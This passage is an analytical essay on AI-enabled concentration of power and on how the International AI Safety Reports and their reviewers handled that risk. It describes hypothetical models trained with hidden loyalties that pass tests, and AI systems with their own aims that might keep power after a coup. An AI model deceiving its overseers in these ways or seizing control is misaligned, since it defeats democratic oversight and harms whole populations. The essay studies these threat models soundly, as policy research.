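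The president later tries to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind US AI. Economic models from the council's own systems predict a collapse if he succeeds, and his proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most proposals and evaluate the options.

### How AI could make a coup easier

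Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the more abrupt version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. The paper describes how AI could remove this obstacle by replacing those people, hiding whom AI systems obey, and giving a few people sole access to the strongest systems.

Replacement is the simplest of these mechanisms. Soldiers can refuse an order to arrest the opposition, but AI systems that replace them might obey it. If the armed forces train those systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, the head of state will already command the forces needed for a coup. This wouldn't require replacing the whole army. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other units not to intervene.

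AI could also help a ruler stay in power. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a totalitarian government could use it to watch an entire population without enlisting millions of citizens as officials. Such officials currently limit what a government can do because some are slow, corrupt or sympathetic to the people they watch.

Hidden loyalties would let someone control AI systems that officially belong to others. An executive might secretly train a model to serve him while behaving normally in every test. If his company used that model to help build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Years later, one of them might run a ministry's computers or an army's drones, and only the executive would know that it obeyed him.

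The evidence for this mechanism is limited. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice. Some researchers expect hidden objectives to become more sophisticated and harder to find as models improve, while others think security measures will be enough.

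Exclusive access matters most if AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all mental work. Davidson and his colleagues consider an extreme case in which one person has millions of such systems helping him take power. The systems could plan his strategy, write propaganda and search the constitution for legal weaknesses. This would also help an elected leader who dismantles democratic checks one at a time without staging a coup.

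A group with much better AI might also hack its opponents' weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army, unlike a bombing, can give the attacker control of the forces instead of destroying them.

A company can gain exclusive access to advanced AI without planning to, because companies use some of their models internally before releasing them and may never release the most dangerous ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how such a company could acquire abilities associated with states, such as advanced intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states may have. It also distinguishes a deliberate coup from an unintentional seizure of power, in which a government comes to rely on a company's AI for critical strategic operations. The company then has power over the government that its executives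 may never have sought.

### The conditions for a coup

These mechanisms need different levels of AI. A loyal automated army requires reliable machines and a government willing to arm them, but not superintelligence. One person would need far more capable AI to outwit a whole state. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of it automating all human occupations only by 2116, so forecasts of this kind depend heavily on the wording of the question.

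A coup using AI also requires people to give the AI systems real authority, or to leave systems that have it open to hackers. Armed forces have good reasons to be cautious, since officers won't want to deploy a weapon if they doubt it will obey the chain of command. Competition with a rival state could weaken that caution, so an arms race between countries might lead to a coup within one of them.

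The plotters' AI must then do what they want. If it has aims of its own, it might help them overthrow the government and then keep power for itself. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead and hand the country to the AI by mistake.

Finally, the people who would lose power must be unable to respond in time. They would include most of today's powerful people, such as politicians, judges and the heads of rival companies. A plotter with a lead of a few weeks would probably have to act before he was ready, but a lead of two years might give him time to place loyal AI systems throughout the government.

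### From an advantage to lasting control

A successful coup gives the plotters control of only one country. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, even the most powerful government doesn't make all the world's important decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it.

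History has many examples of the harm people do with unchecked power. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Even a benevolent ruler could do lasting damage by making his own moral errors permanent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the hypothetical example of AI systems from the 1960s, which would have carried that decade's moral defects into the future.

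It is harder to establish that concentrated power would go uncorrected. The threats to a dictatorship include its leader's death, revolts at home and foreign rivals. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could weaken all of these, since a government of AI systems could preserve a dead leader's values, automated forces could put down a revolt, and a single global power would have no foreign rivals. The last point depends on one country or company getting far ahead of the rest of the world and staying there.

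*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think a small lead could grow. If two countries follow the same growth path and one is a year ahead, its percentage lead stays the same when growth is steady but can widen when growth keeps accelerating.

For example, suppose that a country's output is inversely proportional to the number of years left before some future date, and that this date comes one year sooner for the leader than for the country behind. When the country behind has ten years left, the leader has nine and produces about 11% more. When the country behind has two years left, the leader has one and produces twice as much, even though its lead is still one year.

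Growth cannot accelerate forever, so the country behind could eventually catch up. To prevent this, the leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one. 80,000 Hours suggests seizing resources in space as one possibility, though it doubts whether arriving first would give a country lasting control of them.

At less extreme growth rates, a country would need a long time to dominate the world economy through growth alone. If it started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would need about 24 years to reach 99%. It would have to keep its best AI from spreading that whole time, while every other government had a strong reason to steal or copy it.

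*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies the argument to democracies that hope to win the race for superintelligence and use their lead to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Whoever controlled the winning system could carry out a "snap coup" and subvert any political or military authority, including the democracy that built it. A government racing to protect democracy from a foreign dictator would therefore need safeguards against its own officials and contractors.

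Later work has also shifted some attention away from coups. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar emphasised more gradual ways a small elite could gain effective control over global political and economic decisions. The 80,000 Hours guide also considers economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning anything that makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and organise against it. For example, AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them. The guide calls epistemic interference the least studied part of the problem.

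### Objections

Power may stay dispersed. AI might improve more slowly than expected, or AI research might speed up so little that competitors can keep pace. Strong competition could give ordinary people access to very good models, and existing laws might be enough to prevent abuse. 80,000 Hours accepts that all of these are possible but worries that AI could develop faster than institutions can adapt. The risk therefore depends largely on how big a lead one developer can gain, which nobody can yet measure.

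Some people might also welcome some concentration, because a single developer would have no competitor to hurry it, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make a biological weapon. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, fewer teams generally means less danger. But the prospect of a single winner could make the race more dangerous before it ends. If the winner could permanently dominate the losers, losing would be much worse (higher "enmity" in the model), and teams would have more reason to give up safety for speed.

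Attempts to prevent concentration of power may also backfire. Tighter government control of AI companies makes it harder for their executives to seize power, but could make it easier for officials. Publicising the danger might suggest the idea to ambitious people, or lead them to act before someone else does. 80,000 Hours prefers measures that are difficult to abuse, such as checking models for hidden loyalties. Hadshar also supports giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a parliament, for example, could examine what the executive's systems are doing.

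### Corporate power today

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes much of the problem as already present. A few cloud companies control the infrastructure that developers need, and companies with more data and computing power can build better products, which bring in more of both. As AI spreads, people might be unable to take part in society without using systems that a handful of companies control. States can also concentrate power, and both democratic and authoritarian governments have spent more on AI surveillance.

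In this account, a company could become very powerful by selling a useful service and lobbying legally, without secret loyalties or superintelligence. A regulator might hesitate to punish a firm whose software runs the regulator's office, and a start-up may have to rent its computers from a competitor. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a stronger version, in which corporations gain so much control over the political system that they drown out citizens' voices.

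Someone who sees the problem this way would probably begin with competition law, public computing infrastructure and limits on surveillance, while someone worried about coups would want to know whose orders military AI follows. Both would want transparency, because in either case regulators and the public need to know what companies can do.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report contains some evidence that corporate power over AI is highly concentrated. Bengio and colleagues write that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also cite an estimate that a single company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any given time.

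Other evidence casts doubt on the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that this concentration is "nearly impossible to reverse". Developers can now train a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) and spread training over several data centres. Both help smaller organisations build powerful systems. However, distillation cannot take them past the frontier, because they need someone else's better model to learn from. A few companies could therefore keep the newest abilities to themselves while slightly older ones spread widely, and Davidson and his colleagues worry about this exclusive access to the newest systems.

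### What the two editions covered

The January 2025 edition's entry on market concentration was closer to the account of present corporate power than to the one about coups. It attributed the concentration largely to the cost of building leading models, which only a few companies can afford. It concluded that these companies had gained a great deal of power over how people develop and use AI, which raised questions about how to govern them.

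The entry covered power, but mainly power over AI itself, such as deciding what a chatbot may say. Political power goes further, because it includes control over what a parliament may do. The entry also paired concentration with single points of failure, which directed attention to accidents. A bank can protect itself from a supplier's faults by keeping a second supplier, but this does little to limit either company's influence over legislators.

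The 2026 edition has no section on power concentration, although India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists it in his foreword among the wider impacts that the edition reviews.

His description is only loosely accurate. The clearest passage is in a box about attacks on AI systems, within the section on cyberattacks, where Bengio and colleagues write that tampering could allow "an individual or small group" to gain significant, covert influence over highly capable models. This is essentially the argument about hidden loyalties, but officials interested in constitutional safeguards might not look for it there.

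Other passages contain pieces of the argument, but they don't explain how a small group might use AI to escape elections, courts or regulators. The section on how developers build general-purpose AI notes that outsiders know very little about systems that companies use only internally, which is relevant to exclusive access. The estimate about AI chips appears in a discussion of whether chip production will limit progress. The section on societal resilience mentions surveillance and social control in one sentence.

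### Possible reasons for the omission

Davidson and Hadshar both belonged to the 2026 edition's writing group, so the team included people who knew the argument well. According to a disclaimer, the edition does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the group, and the list of contributors does not show whether Davidson or Hadshar proposed a section on power.

Bengio and colleagues give only a general reason for the omission. They narrowed the report's scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they state that their chapter on risks is not an exhaustive survey. The narrower scope could explain why they dropped the old entry on market concentration. It explains the absence of AI-enabled coups less well, because exclusive access to the best models and hidden loyalties in them become more dangerous as those models improve.

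The report may have left out concentration of power partly because the evidence is thin, though this is an inference. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, and as of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, so there was little research to summarise. But Bengio and colleagues say in their introduction that they focus on emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence is a reason to include the subject and describe the uncertainty.

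Political sensitivity may also explain the omission, though this is a more speculative inference. The UK government houses part of the secretariat, AI companies review drafts, and the governments that nominated advisers include those of China and Saudi Arabia, which do not face competitive national elections. A section on how rulers could use AI to stay in power would have been awkward for some of them, and the writers might have avoided it without being asked.

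However, the published account of the process gives no sign of such pressure, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The 2026 edition also discusses cyberattacks by state-linked groups, so its writers did not avoid every subject that might embarrass a government. The only minister to mention concentration of power in a foreword presented it as something the edition covered.

Overlap with malicious use is perhaps the most plausible explanation, though it too is an inference. Someone who plants a hidden loyalty in a model is deliberately misusing AI, which would explain why the passage on tampering is in the section on cyberattacks. But a coup also depends on who commands an automated army and who has access to the best systems, and neither is a cybersecurity question. A government that slowly comes to depend on one company fits malicious use even less well, because everyone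 involved may be acting legally and in good faith.

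## How AI safety and AI ethics reviewers judged the scope

Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, January 2025; Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) name and thank the outside specialists who commented on drafts, but neither reproduces their comments. The UK government says only that the chair and writers considered all the feedback on the 2025 edition and included it where needed. By comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

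The report doesn't name everyone who had a say in it. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks*, Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, describes himself as a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI experts. Of the three experts he singles out, only Susan Leavy is on the 2025 list of contributors.

Most of the evidence comes from what people published under their own names. A reviewer who published nothing may have liked the list of risks, disliked it or had no opinion.

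The reviewers who published belong roughly to two research communities, though many people work in both. AI safety researchers mostly study severe harm from advanced systems, such as loss of control. AI ethics researchers mostly study harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance, and ask who holds power over the technology.

### Dobbe's objection to a technical idea of safety

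Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responded to the January 2025 edition about a week after it came out. Dobbe works at Delft University of Technology and was earlier a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies. He writes from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with accidents in software-based systems for decades.

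System safety treats safety as a property of a whole system. For an aircraft, that system includes the software, the pilots, their training, the airline's procedures and the weather, so an engineer who examines only the software cannot tell whether the flight is safe.

Dobbe finds a narrow definition of safety in the International AI Safety Report's glossary. It defines an AI system as safe if it avoids harmful outputs, and a "system" as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or a content filter. This definition of a system excludes the user. It also excludes work instructions, staff training and decisions not to use AI at all, so anyone who starts from the glossary may overlook these as remedies.

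Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug. A developer who thinks only about outputs will look for a better filter. Someone trained in system safety would also ask who checks the dose, how much time they have, and whether the hospital should have used a chatbot for this.

Dobbe's central charge is that the report confuses safety with reliability. He takes the distinction from Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in system safety, and makes two claims:

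- **Reliability is not enough for safety.** A facial recognition system that works perfectly can help its owner persecute a minority.
- **Safety does not always need reliability.** Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm", which the report uses for malfunctions. The phrase refers to users' intentions, but developers who know that their models invent facts can foresee the resulting harm. He fears that this wording shifts responsibility to people who cannot realistically spot the fault.

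He thinks most current safety techniques come too late, because developers first train a large model and then adjust it with human feedback or filter its output. This can make a model more reliable, but nobody can call it safe without knowing where people will use it. General-purpose models make the problem worse because of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limits like the strength of steel, so engineers keep adding functions and patches until nobody fully understands what the software should do.

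Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, he prefers simpler models that engineers can analyse, or no AI.

Dobbe's criticism of the glossary is convincing, because the definitions leave out much of what causes accidents. His conclusion about general-purpose AI is harder to accept in full. If pilots can fly safely with unreliable forecasts, a hospital might be able to use an unreliable model safely for one limited task, with good checks. He would probably answer that forecasters know how their forecasts fail, but nobody can say in advance how a large model will. So the disagreement is about whether a hospital can design adequate checks for errors it cannot predict.

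He also calls the report's main conclusions "quite comprehensive and informative" and welcomes its statement that general-purpose AI needs system safety methods. He complains that this statement is missing from the executive summary and the recommendations, although the report makes no recommendations.

### Dobbe on the list of systemic risks

Dobbe names the six systemic risks without disputing any of them. He says that for all three of the report's risk categories, the writers don't consider how complete their lists are or explain how they decided what to include. He asks what might be missing and what an inclusive list would require, but he doesn't propose one.

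His opening pages describe three crises that he thinks AI is making worse: damage to the environment, growing inequality, and attacks on democracy by the people who own important technology. The January 2025 edition had a long entry on the environment, and its entry on the research divide covered inequality between countries. It had no entry on the political power of technology billionaires, which is the clearest gap between his concerns and the report's systemic risk category.

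The question about process still applied a year later, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope without explaining how they chose between individual risks.

System safety might also be less useful for systemic risks than for malfunctions. It would suit single points of failure well, since a hospital can map what depends on a supplier and arrange a backup. But Dobbe describes a system as things that act together towards a common goal, and a labour market has no common goal and nobody in charge of its design. A government that wants to help young copywriters can't redesign the labour market the way engineers redesign a cockpit after an accident. It has to use taxes, training or labour law, and some voters will object to each.

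The 2026 edition lists Dobbe among about 70 informal reviewers. Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with him on hazard analysis for AI, became one of the four core writers, and their co-author AJung Moon was another informal reviewer. The risk management chapter also changed in the direction he had wanted. Its title went from "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025 to "Risk management" in 2026, and the new chapter includes a section on building societal resilience. This edition covers a wider range of remedies than the 2025 one but a narrower range of systemic risks. None of this proves that Dobbe influenced the text or approved of it.

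### Other responses to the 2024 and 2025 editions

In August 2024, a large group writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, considered how to organise international scientific assessments of AI. They wrote that the interim edition had achieved a great deal in a short time, but with a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short initial mandate. They were comparing the project with the broader assessment that the United Nations was then planning. They are unlikely to have meant by "narrow" that the systemic risk category was too short, because the interim edition already contained all six of its subjects.

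The Carnegie Endowment later reviewed both full editions, and its researcher Scott Singer joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. By then, the report's scope had narrowed further.

Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, commented more directly on the systemic risk category. His slides, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, go through its entries one at a time. He makes a small criticism of the entry on market concentration and single points of failure, which he thinks overlooks the economic inequality that concentration also creates, within countries as well as between them.

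Knott and Dobbe both doubt that more efficient models will reduce AI's total energy use. They were writing soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that apparently needed much less computing power than its rivals. Knott mentions the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something as it becomes more efficient and therefore cheaper, and Dobbe makes the same point.

Knott's slides also interpret the category differently from the report. They describe systemic risks as side effects rather than harm from use, and add open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as a seventh entry. The report defines the category by widespread deployment and discusses open-weight models separately, after all three categories. Since a careful computer scientist read the category so differently, the definition probably doesn't make clear what its entries have in common.

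He judges the report favourably overall, calling it "really good" on science and engineering and on the political and economic problems around AI safety. He mainly wanted more advice. He asks "So what do you recommend??!" on the slide about copyright, and ends the talk with suggestions such as transparency laws for companies and better funding for regulators. His objection is more to the report's mandate than to its choice of risks.

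Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, contributed to the 2025 edition of the report, as did Arvind Narayanan, with whom he wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. In Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor praises the report as an evidence-based overview at a time when, he says, debate had shifted towards speculation and existential risk. He also thinks it helps to set out where experts with "wildly different opinions" disagree, since those areas often need more research.

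Kapoor led the report's section on open models, so he is approving of work he contributed to. He doesn't discuss the systemic category in the article, but his method has consequences for it. He wants analysts to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already allows. In one exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students used a language model to collect information relevant to a biological weapon, but all of it was already on Wikipedia.

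This test works for a single release or misuse, but less well for harm that builds up slowly. When one publisher replaces one translator with AI, it adds almost nothing to the loss of human influence, and the same is true of the next publisher. An analyst who assessed each decision separately could find a negligible marginal risk every time and miss the total harm.

*Publication of the International Scientific Report* (2024) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI safety write, when the interim edition came out. Reproducing the official summary there suggests interest in the report, but the post does not evaluate the report's categories.

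### Ethics organisations on the wider safety agenda

Several AI ethics organisations have published views on summits, laws or military AI that are relevant to the report's scope. These statements show the organisations' priorities, but they were not reviews of the report and do not show what the organisations thought of it.

Amba Kak, a head of the AI Now Institute, was one of three civil society representatives at a summit where governments committed to testing AI models before release. In the institute's *Global Leaders Commit to Pre-Deployment AI Safety Testing*, she praises these commitments but warns that society could further entrench "the dominance of a handful of private actors". A model can pass every safety test and still leave its developer with too much power, which is close to the International AI Safety Report's own distinction between malfunctions and systemic risks.

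Before the Paris summit, organisers presented AI partly as a tool for sustainability. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, the two replied that AI itself strains the climate and that its infrastructure must stay within the planet's limits. They also objected to the prominence of military AI at the summit and attributed that prominence to "AI race logics".

The AI Now Institute developed this objection in a report on military AI. It argues that people use an unsubstantiated story of an AI arms race, along with speculation about existential risk, to justify deploying unreliable systems faster. It says armed forces would not accept comparable standards for nuclear systems. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, blames AI labs and technologists for putting life-or-death decisions in the hands of people with little public accountability.

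AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* criticises governments, companies and donors for putting superintelligence above questions of democracy. One of its examples is the funder Open Philanthropy, which by its count has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The figure is evidence that the field has substantial funding, but judging how unequal the funding is would require comparable figures for ethics research.

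The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reviewed drafts of both full editions of the International AI Safety Report. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), the institute proposed five tests for a planned UK law, including who decides what "safe AI" means and what powers to intervene regulators would have. Dobbe similarly asked who chose the list of risks, although the institute was discussing legislation.

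Salvaggio, who criticizes the UN panel, shares Dobbe's view that definitions shape policy. He worries that countries without their own AI researchers may rely on the panel's framing alone, which could make it harder for other agencies to work out who is responsible for harm. He adds that the panel's report largely leaves out the harms documented by Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair. Even a panel with a broader mandate may therefore produce a report that ethics researchers find too narrow.

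### Who joined and who left

The contributor lists are easier to compare than opinions. They show much more change among the writers than among the people who advised them.

| Role | January 2025 | February 2026 | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing group | 28 people | 24 people | 12 |
| Senior advisers | 32 people | 24 people | 23 |
| Civil society reviewers | 19 organisations | 30 organisations | 18 |
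| Industry reviewers | 14 companies | 18 companies | 11 |

Deborah Raji, Emma Strubell and Chinasa Okolo are in the 2025 writing group but not the 2026 one. Raji is known for auditing facial recognition systems, Strubell for measuring the energy that language models consume, and Okolo for her work on AI in Africa and other developing regions. Raji and Okolo had been with the project since the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which lists them as authors.

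Tobin South and Shayne Longpre, who led the sections behind two of the removed entries, also left the writing group. South had led the privacy sections of Bengio's January 2025 edition, and Longpre the copyright section. South returned in 2026 as an informal reviewer. Shutterstock, which licenses photographs and so has a direct interest in copyright, reviewed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

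Five of the twelve newcomers to the writing group had written about disempowerment or concentrated power: Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A sixth newcomer, Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, was lead author on *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which is about AI that companies use only internally.

The lists only partly support the conclusion that AI safety replaced AI ethics. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also left the writing group, as did Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Kapoor stayed, and Rismani, who had worked with one of the report's critics, joined as a core writer. The lists do not show why anyone joined or left, or whether the scope changed before the writing group did.

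Who worked on the edition is also a poor guide to what it covers. The entries on privacy and copyright are gone, and so are the people who had led them. But the people who had written about power and disempowerment joined, and the edition still has no section on concentration of power and only a few sentences on the gradual loss of human influence across society.

Nine of the 32 senior advisers left, and only Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University joined. Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Marietje Schaake and Gaël Varoquaux advised on both editions. Dobbe cites Schaake's work on threats to democracy and Varoquaux's on the environmental costs of larger models, so some of the best-known evidence behind his criticism came from people who were already advising Bengio.

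The civil society reviewers include organisations from both the AI ethics and AI safety communities. The 2026 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithm Audit and the Mozilla Foundation, as well as SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for Law & AI. Neither the AI Now Institute nor the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, is on the list for either edition.

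### Shared worries about power

The named critics come closest to agreeing about concentrated power. Dobbe writes that wealthy technology owners are weakening democracies, and Kak worries about companies that dominate the economy and social institutions. Davidson and Hadshar fear that a small group could use AI to escape democratic control altogether.

Bengio shares the concern. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published as the report's second full edition came out, he said that AI could help companies create or preserve monopolies and help politicians strengthen their hold on power against opponents. He added that such issues don't get the attention they deserve from the media and the public. The edition he was launching has no section on the subject, though he wasn't criticising the report.

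The omission is easy to miss. Transformer described the 2026 edition as covering the "full range" of risks from general-purpose AI, although the report never claimed to do so. A journalist who covers AI safety might be expected to notice the omission, and a busy official has less time to look for it.

Both communities would probably have supported a section on power, but its writers would have had to decide which problem it covered. Kak and Dobbe describe a problem that already exists and hold identifiable companies responsible. Much of Davidson and Hadshar's work concerns systems that don't exist yet, including armies of machines and models with secret loyalties. Someone who distrusts speculation as Kapoor does might accept an account of who owns the chips today but reject a scenario about a coup. The section could include both if it presented the evidence for each separately.

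Safety and ethics reviewers disagree more sharply about AI races. *Racing to the Precipice* and much other safety work treats competition as a real danger because it could make developers cut corners. The AI Now Institute regards the arms race largely as a story that helps companies sell unsafe products to armed forces. Both sides would like armed forces and companies to slow down, and both could be right, since a false belief in a race can start a real one. But in an entry on races, a safety researcher would ask how to make rivals trust each other, while AI Now would first ask for evidence that the race exists.

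Dobbe, Kak and Myers West treat AI's effect on the environment as central to whether AI does more harm than good, but the 2026 rule classes it as a broader impact that other assessments can cover. All three were writing before Bengio and colleagues removed the environmental entry, so they were not judging that decision. Still, they would be unlikely to accept a frontier test as a neutral way to choose which risks to include, because they object to larger models and more data centres.
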